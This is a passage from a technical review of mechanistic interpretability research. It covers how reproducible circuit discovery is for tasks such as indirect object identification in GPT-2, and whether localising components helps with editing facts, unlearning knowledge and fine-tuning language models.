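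Averaging over many prompts makes an edge's score much more stable. If the score's standard deviation across prompts equals its mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of a tenth of the mean. But building a circuit requires a cutoff, and small errors can change which edges near the cutoff are included.

Researchers usually compare two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. On this measure, the Jaccard index, two circuits of 100 edges that share half their edges have an overlap of only 50/150, or 0.33.

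Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of their prompts for each of three tasks, including IOI, and searched for a circuit on each resample. Across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the average overlap between the circuits was 0.56. It was higher with newly generated prompts (0.79) or paraphrases (0.80). This is surprising, since resampling only reuses the original prompts. It is possibly because a resample leaves out over a third of those prompts and repeats others, which makes the data less varied.

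Changing the method had a larger effect. On IOI in the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, two gradient methods produced circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one edge. However, both circuits' predictions differed from the model's on about 69% of prompts, so the small overlap is weak evidence about how much working circuits would vary. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because better estimates or more data might reduce it.

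### One task under thousands of settings

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether circuits could supply this information. A filed explanation is of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same model and software, would file a contradictory one.

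Mahale tested whether another analyst would find the same components for the IOI task in GPT-2 small by varying seven choices, such as the ablation, the evaluation metric and the counterfactual prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment. The plan had 18,480 combinations of settings, but one option for scoring edges crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the required threshold.

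Mahale discarded 78% of the combinations that used sufficiency, which measures what a circuit can do by itself, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the final circuits instead of the planned 25%.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", applied to 41% of the circuits, and the next, "late layers, sparse", applied to 28%. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if it holds for nearly all defensible settings, and even the loosest version of this rule requires 80%.

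Statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The table shows how this percentage changes when the circuits have something in common, and compares it with the percentage for random circuits where Mahale reports one.

| Pairs compared | What the statement covers | Discovered circuits that differ | Random circuits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two | Layers and size | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same evaluation metric | Layers and size | 59.4% | – |
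| Any two | Layers only | 57.3% | – |
| Same number of edges | Layers and size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same number of edges | Layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones are more consistent overall than random ones. Random circuits appear more consistent in the first row only because of circuit size. A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP in the model, so it always produces the same statement.

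Size also explains much of the disagreement among discovered circuits, which had between 10 and 10,000 edges. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same statement, which the counts show must be "early layers, distributed". Ten edges from inside one of them could easily be described as "late layers, sparse". So "early layers" and "late layers" need not conflict, though Mahale calls them contradictory. The IOI mechanism, for example, runs from Duplicate Token Heads in the first layer to Name Movers near the end.

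The study's median overlap of 4% of edges is even more sensitive to circuit size. A ten-edge circuit inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of 0.1%. Given how many circuits there were of each size, the median would be about 5% even if every smaller circuit were contained in every larger one. The mean is better evidence of real differences, because it was 14% and would have been about 29% with that nesting.

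Some disagreement remains among circuits of the same size, and the 27% average understates it for smaller circuits. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges always agreed with others of the same size, which lowers the average. At each smaller size, 34–58% of pairs differed. Standardising only circuit size would therefore not make the statements reliable. But the study covers one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

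### Different edges that work equally well

Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for sequence-copying circuits in five Pythia models. They ran three searches in each model for each of five conditions, which differed in how common the tokens were, and found 75 circuits in total. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, the average overlap was 0.39 between circuits from the same condition and 0.37 between circuits from different conditions. Only about a quarter of the edges in that model's circuits recurred in all three searches on the same condition.

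The circuits nevertheless worked almost equally well on one another's data. When searches were run on the same condition, a circuit's accuracy on another search's test prompts was 99–102% of its accuracy on its own search's prompts. To compare conditions, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges unique to one. The added edges helped on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on the condition they came from.

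The ACDC search may keep only one of two interchangeable routes, and a tiny difference in the data can determine which. Consistent with this, the edges unique to one condition tended to rank at or below the cutoff on an independent importance score, while the shared edges ranked well above it.

The test might have been unable to detect different mechanisms. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy a token from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used attention for copying and MLPs for recall.

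In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they use such different parts of a model. It might miss subtler differences, such as one edge carrying different information at different token positions.

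### Keeping a component or keeping its edges

A circuit made of edges can also seem better than it is if the test restores edges outside the circuit. Suppose a search keeps the edge from head A to head B but rejects those from A to C and D. An edge-level test restores only the edge from A to B, while a source-level test restores everything A sends, including the edges to C and D.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the tests on the edges common to all five conditions. In the largest Pythia model, keeping only these edges gave an accuracy of about 12%. Keeping every outgoing edge of the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. An analyst using the source-level test would conclude that the common edges were enough for the task, but in the largest model most of the performance came from edges shared by only three or four conditions.

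If a claim is about edges, restoring whole components tests a different and usually much larger circuit. This doesn't always produce a better score than restoring only the edges, as Miller and colleagues' tests of the published IOI circuit showed.

### Two IOI circuits with almost no edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits that perform the same task. They learned which edges of GPT-2 small to keep for the IOI task, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both gave the right name a higher score than the other name on every prompt with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, compared with about 46 for two random circuits of those sizes.

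Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, searches that differed only in their random starting points had just 20 edges in common. Chen and colleagues explain that a model's answer is the sum of many small contributions. With enough edges, very different subsets can produce nearly the same total, and the answer stays the same as long as the total favours the right name by some margin. Yavuz similarly found separate groups of neurons that could each flip an answer.

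Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many competing mechanisms for the task, all active during normal operation. Their results also support a less radical view, that the circuits share a core mechanism. All 20 circuits have 11 edges in common, whereas circuits of this size would probably share none by chance. Those 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name on over 90% of prompts.

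Just three of the edges reached 86.7%. They connect the input to the first MLP, that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is the copy suppression head, which lowers the logits of words it attends to. No edge in this circuit reaches the head's queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" about twice as much and leave "Mary" with the higher logit.

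If this explanation is right, the three-edge circuit solves the task in a way the complete model does not. In a normal run, head 10.7 attends mainly to "Mary" and makes the right answer less likely. A search that rewards right answers can therefore assemble a new solution from the model's parts. High accuracy with everything outside the circuit set to zero does not show that the model normally uses the circuit's mechanism.

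Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are dispensable. When they prohibited all three, new searches failed on the full task but succeeded on prompts with only one order of names. This is weak evidence because fixing the order makes the task much easier. If the indirect object always comes first, a circuit can answer correctly by always choosing the first name, without detecting which name is repeated.

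In the complete model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the edges form a single chain, so removing one should already break it. The drop in accuracy must involve other routes that use the same edges.

### Interchangeable samples or rival claims?

The studies seem to disagree about whether different circuits have the same function, but they compared different kinds of circuits and measured function differently.

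| Study | What differed between searches | How the circuits performed | Test of whether they do the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Token frequency and sample of prompts | 86–96% average accuracy, except in the smallest model | Accuracy on one another's prompts |
| Mahale | Seven choices in the analysis | 51–95% accuracy, depending on size | Whether they are right on the same prompts |
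| Chen and colleagues | Random starts and a penalty for shared edges | Almost 100% accuracy | Whether each one is accurate |

Mahale rejected the possibility that the circuits were interchangeable samples of one mechanism, because they tended to be right on different prompts. Two circuits were both right or both wrong 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. For example, if two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of prompts and both wrong on 1%. They will therefore agree 82% of the time, but their kappa will be 0. A kappa of 1 would mean that they always succeed and fail together.

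This result is less decisive than it looks because a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size did little better than guessing between the two names. These small circuits differ from working ones, but they don't offer a rival explanation of how the model succeeds. The larger circuits were accurate but still had a kappa below 0.05, so they made different mistakes.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits might also have failed on different prompts. Pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, excluding the smallest model, but circuits with the same accuracy would agree on roughly 76–92% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that the circuits fail on the same prompts, and the two studies may not conflict on this point.

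Circuits also differ most from the model on its mistakes. The published IOI circuit reproduces few of GPT-2 small's errors, and Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in three circuits from automated methods. With everything else replaced by averages, these three matched at least 97.3% of the model's correct choices, but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. Comparing errors can distinguish between such circuits when accuracy can't, because nearly all of them get the same easy prompts right. Adding 63 head-and-position pairs to the published circuit raised its match with the model's errors from 14% to 75% on new prompts, with little effect on the other prompts.

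The answer therefore depends on why the circuits differ. Repeated searches with the same method and task mostly seem to find different edges of the same mechanism, as the transfer tests and shared cores indicate. Changing the ablation or the counterfactual prompt can change the question being asked, so circuits that differ may each be correct. Some small or unfaithful circuits explain nothing. Some accurate circuits, perhaps including Chen and colleagues' three-edge one, may describe computations the full model doesn't perform.

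Even if two circuits are interchangeable, an analyst may describe them differently in technical documentation, writing "early layers" for one and "late layers" for the other. The analyst should then make a broader claim that holds for both circuits.

### What would make the results more repeatable?

Repeating the search is the simplest improvement. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and five for models with a billion or more parameters, keeping only the edges that most of the searches find. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Finding their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly 10 each, so repeating the search is practical for small models but would take a lot of compute for large ones. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, repeats each search on three samples of data and reports the average overlap.

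Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of 100 edges with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89 edges. None of the five Pythia models met this standard in Bayat Makou and colleagues' repeated searches, although the circuits transferred almost perfectly. Overlap is therefore useful for deciding how much to trust a list of edges, but it is a poor test of whether the circuits work the same way. Testing each circuit on the others' prompts, at the level of edges, is a more direct test.

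A stricter target for the search also seems to help. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning on the IOI task, the minimum overlap was 0.06 among circuits trained only to choose the right name and 0.34 among circuits trained to match the model's whole output distribution. Fewer circuits can match the whole distribution because there is more to reproduce. Checking circuits against the model's errors as well would rule out more of them.

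Repeatability doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) found circuits in image classifiers by combining results from 1,000 random deletions, and overlap between repeated runs stayed above 0.95 even for the least stable image classes. This largely solves the problem of random variation within one method. But as the XOR network shows, a method that always returns the same circuit may be making the same arbitrary choice every time.

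Analysts need to vary the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting how much results change with random seeds, small changes in settings and paraphrased prompts. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for a public platform where researchers can add replications, criticisms and negative results to a finding at any time.

Mahale's proposed protocol is the most specific. An analyst would list every defensible setting in advance, use published code to turn circuits into statements, and report what share of the settings support the filed statement. A regulator would still have to decide which settings are defensible, but not which one is correct. Agreement would look lower than it is if the analysis included circuits that perform no better than chance, and higher if it excluded every method that disagrees.

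## Does knowing the responsible components make it possible to change the model?

Analysts who disagree about which components matter can test their lists by changing the model. For example, if the S-Inhibition Heads determine where the Name Movers attend, redirecting the S-Inhibition Heads should change the model's answers in a predictable way. A developer might also want to change a model to correct a mistake or delete someone's private data without affecting anything else.

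### What a successful edit confirms

A successful edit can be weak evidence that the edited components were responsible for the behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) repeated an experiment that made the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful. The original experiment selected the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and added a fixed vector to each head's output. Doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the selected heads appeared to have a special role.

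Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to make the model prefer true answers. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as editing every head at once, but editing a random set of 16 heads often worked just as well. Five of 24 randomly picked heads matched the best result when edited alone, though none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

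A trained edit brings in information from its own training data, so it can succeed at a place that the model never used for the task. Ablation brings in much less information, because it mostly removes what a component was contributing. An edit is better evidence if the analyst fixes it in advance and correctly predicts how later components will respond. A failed edit is also ambiguous, since the fixed vectors failed at random heads where a better edit worked.

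### Using the IOI heads on another task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) made a prediction of this kind in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first repeated the IOI analysis in GPT-2 medium and found the same main classes of head as in GPT-2 small. But the larger model's negative head attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model predict the correct name.

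They then studied a task with no names. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Given one worked example, GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

Path patching revealed a mechanism similar to the one for IOI. Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that the question repeats an object from the list. Content gatherer heads copy information about that object to the last token, and mover heads then copy a colour into the answer. The top 2% of heads for each task made up 32 heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) were important for both tasks, though this percentage depends on the 2% cutoff. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and the negative head mattered only for IOI, and three content gatherer heads mattered only for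 the colour task.

The inhibition heads were active on the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced these heads and the negative head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| The negative head | 78.1% |
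| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The researchers had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong colours, so this is not a usable repair. The negative head's result is unsurprising, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads provide better evidence. Forcing them made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as the IOI account predicts, and roughly tripled the mover heads' direct contribution to the right answer. The experiment supports the claim that the two tasks share a mechanism for choosing among alternatives, but it doesn't show how to make the model use that mechanism correctly by itself.

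### Choosing components to ablate

Shah and colleagues tested whether component scores can guide edits that work on new examples. Their method, COAR-EDIT, needs a few target examples on which the model should change and some reference examples on which it should not. It first fits COAR's regression scores for every example. For each component i, it then compares the scores on the two sets:

τᵢ = (mean target score − mean reference score) / √(target variance/number of targets + reference variance/number of references)

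The score τᵢ is the statistic from a two-sample t-test. A negative score means that ablating the component should raise the model's margin for the right answer. The analyst ablates the k components with the most negative scores to improve performance on the targets, or the k with the most positive scores to reduce it. The analyst chooses k, for example by cross-validation.

Dividing by the variation favours components with consistent effects. For example, two components might both average zero on 100 reference examples, while on 25 target examples the first averages −0.3 and the second −0.5. If the standard deviation on both sets is 0.5 for the first component and 2 for the second, then τ is −2.7 for the first and −1.1 for the second. The rule therefore chooses the first component, even though its average effect is smaller.

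Shah and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which half the aeroplane pictures contained a blue square. Adding the square to test pictures lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. COAR-EDIT used ten pairs of pictures, with and without the square, to select 25 filters, about 1% of the total. Ablating them raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than 1%. In another classifier, ablating 8 of 22,720 filters lowered accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy.

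These edits are more practical than forcing attention onto wrong answers because they work on new pictures without anyone supplying the answer. But the researchers already knew about the blue square, and all five of their editing tasks used image models. They also say ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Much of the debate about language models concerns facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", after which a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the encodings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The analyst then restores the original MLP outputs at one token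 across several neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns.

On average, the effects were largest in early to middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues therefore designed an editing method, ROME, that rewrites a fact by changing the output matrix of one MLP in this range. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood at nine different layers. They then compared the success of each edit with the effect of restoring activations at the same layer. At layer 6 the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this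 only to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for methods whose success varied more, and for other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

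### Storing, passing on and overriding

Tracing shows where a model's activations carry information about a fact. Hase and colleagues think this is a different question from where an edit would most easily change the model's answer. Suppose five middle layers each add 1 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit to an earlier layer that adds 8 to the logit of "Paris" can change the answer, even if that layer contributed nothing to the original answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME may override information in this way, but they did not test it.

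Tracing also can't distinguish a component that retrieves a fact from one that passes it on, because a restored activation includes the results of everything before it. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025), Nief, Reber and colleagues swapped weights instead of activations to separate these roles. They fine-tuned four language models on facts about films, such as which actors starred together. They then ran each original model with the fine-tuned weights at only some token positions.

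With the fine-tuned weights used only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer, the model ranked the correct answer among its top five predictions nearly as often as it did with full fine-tuning. Using the weights everywhere except those two positions gave almost no correct answers. In some cases, one of the two positions was enough. A model can therefore attach a new fact to a name as it reads the name, or retrieve the fact just before answering. An edit that blocks only one of these routes might leave the fact available through the other.

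A component may thus store a fact, pass it on, or be a convenient place to override it. The distinction matters most for removing knowledge, because an override can leave the old fact in the model.

### Removing knowledge

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing and attribution patching tend to select components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Changing those components may hide the fact in one format while leaving it accessible in others. So they looked instead for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply.

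Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They trained only fact-retrieval layers, components found by causal tracing, or random components, with the same number of trainable parameters in each case. When they switched to multiple-choice questions, editing the fact-retrieval layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the other approaches.

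They then retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the lost knowledge if the edit had targeted retrieval layers, but up to 63% if it had followed causal tracing. This is good evidence that a component's role matters more than the size of its effect on the output. But most approaches did about equally well when the task was to reassign every athlete in one sport to golf, and relearning on the other tasks was too easy or too hard to distinguish them.

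Later tests have given conflicting results on how useful localisation is. In controlled experiments, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*) found that modifying specific parameters does not reliably remove unwanted knowledge. Such tests are difficult partly because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026, *LACUNA*) avoided this problem by storing personal data about invented people in weights they had chosen in advance. They used models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and assigned each group of people its own randomly selected 5% of the eligible weights.

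Boglioni and colleagues scored methods for removing the data on whether they changed the correct weights more than the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, and a method given the locations of the correct weights scored 0.915. Yet the existing method suppressed the addresses almost as well. Good behaviour after an edit is therefore poor evidence that the edit changed the weights that store the information.

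The researchers next fine-tuned the edited models on other people's data and asked for the deleted addresses up to 200 times. Models edited with the method given the correct weights leaked the fewest addresses, but for phone and driving licence numbers, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well. The method given the correct weights also used a different training objective, so its advantage may not come entirely from targeting those weights. Facts that a model learns in ordinary training may also be less confined to particular weights than the planted ones.

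Even correctly located components may contain other knowledge worth keeping. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (November 2026) found that deleting located components worked better than deleting random ones, but accuracy on the targeted facts fell only from 0.90 to 0.66–0.70 before the deletions began to damage neighbouring facts about films. Results are more encouraging for models that process images as well as text. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combined causal tracing with weight transplants and found MLP layers that were important for making such models selectively forget specific people.

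### When training moves the circuit

A circuit describes the model before the edit, but training can change which components produce a prediction. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning and found that attention components changed much more than MLPs, even on tasks the model already did well.

They also compared training all components, only those in the circuit, and an equal number of random ones. On arithmetic, training the circuit worked better than training all components, but no better than training random ones. The benefit therefore seems to come from changing fewer parameters, not from choosing the right ones. They repeated the comparison for removing biological knowledge and for removing the ability to continue repeated sequences. They measured forgetting as 1 minus accuracy on the removed task, and retained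 accuracy on general science questions.

| Components trained | Biology: forgetting / retained accuracy | Repeated sequences: forgetting / retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 / 0.467 | 0.873 / 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 / 0.441 | 0.952 / 0.359 |
| Circuit | 0.736 / 0.457 | 0.955 / 0.367 |

The circuit's advantage over random components was larger for biology, but still only about 0.02 on each measure. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger advantage to MLPs changing less during training. On arithmetic, they got much better results by training the components of a circuit found *after* ordinary fine-tuning. This supports their explanation, but the method is not yet practical, because an analyst must first fine-tune the model to learn which components to train.

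### Finding the components in a 70-billion-parameter model

Editing a large model by its components also requires finding them. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, attempted this in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model with 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it matches the text of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question with its letter, A, B, C or D. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing.

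Direct logit attribution worked without major changes. 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive direct contributions to the right letter. Patching all 45 from a prompt with a different right answer recovered most of the model's performance on that prompt. However, these components are near the end of the mechanism, and the evidence about earlier ones was only preliminary. One earlier head had a total effect far larger than its direct effect. It gathers information from the text of the correct answer, and later "correct letter" heads use that information to find the matching label.

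Explaining what the correct letter heads compute was harder. Lieberum and colleagues could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance, and suspected that these dimensions represented an item's place in the list. Changing the punctuation between answers made no significant difference, which fits this explanation. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by loss. The heads seem to use both an item's place in the list and the identity of its label, so an edit based on the simpler explanation could fail when the labels change.

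Researchers have since applied related methods to other large models. For example, they used Edge Pruning on the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama. Goodfire's *Lion King* demonstration in Qwen3-32B shows that researchers can make targeted changes to a model of that size without fully understanding the mechanism.
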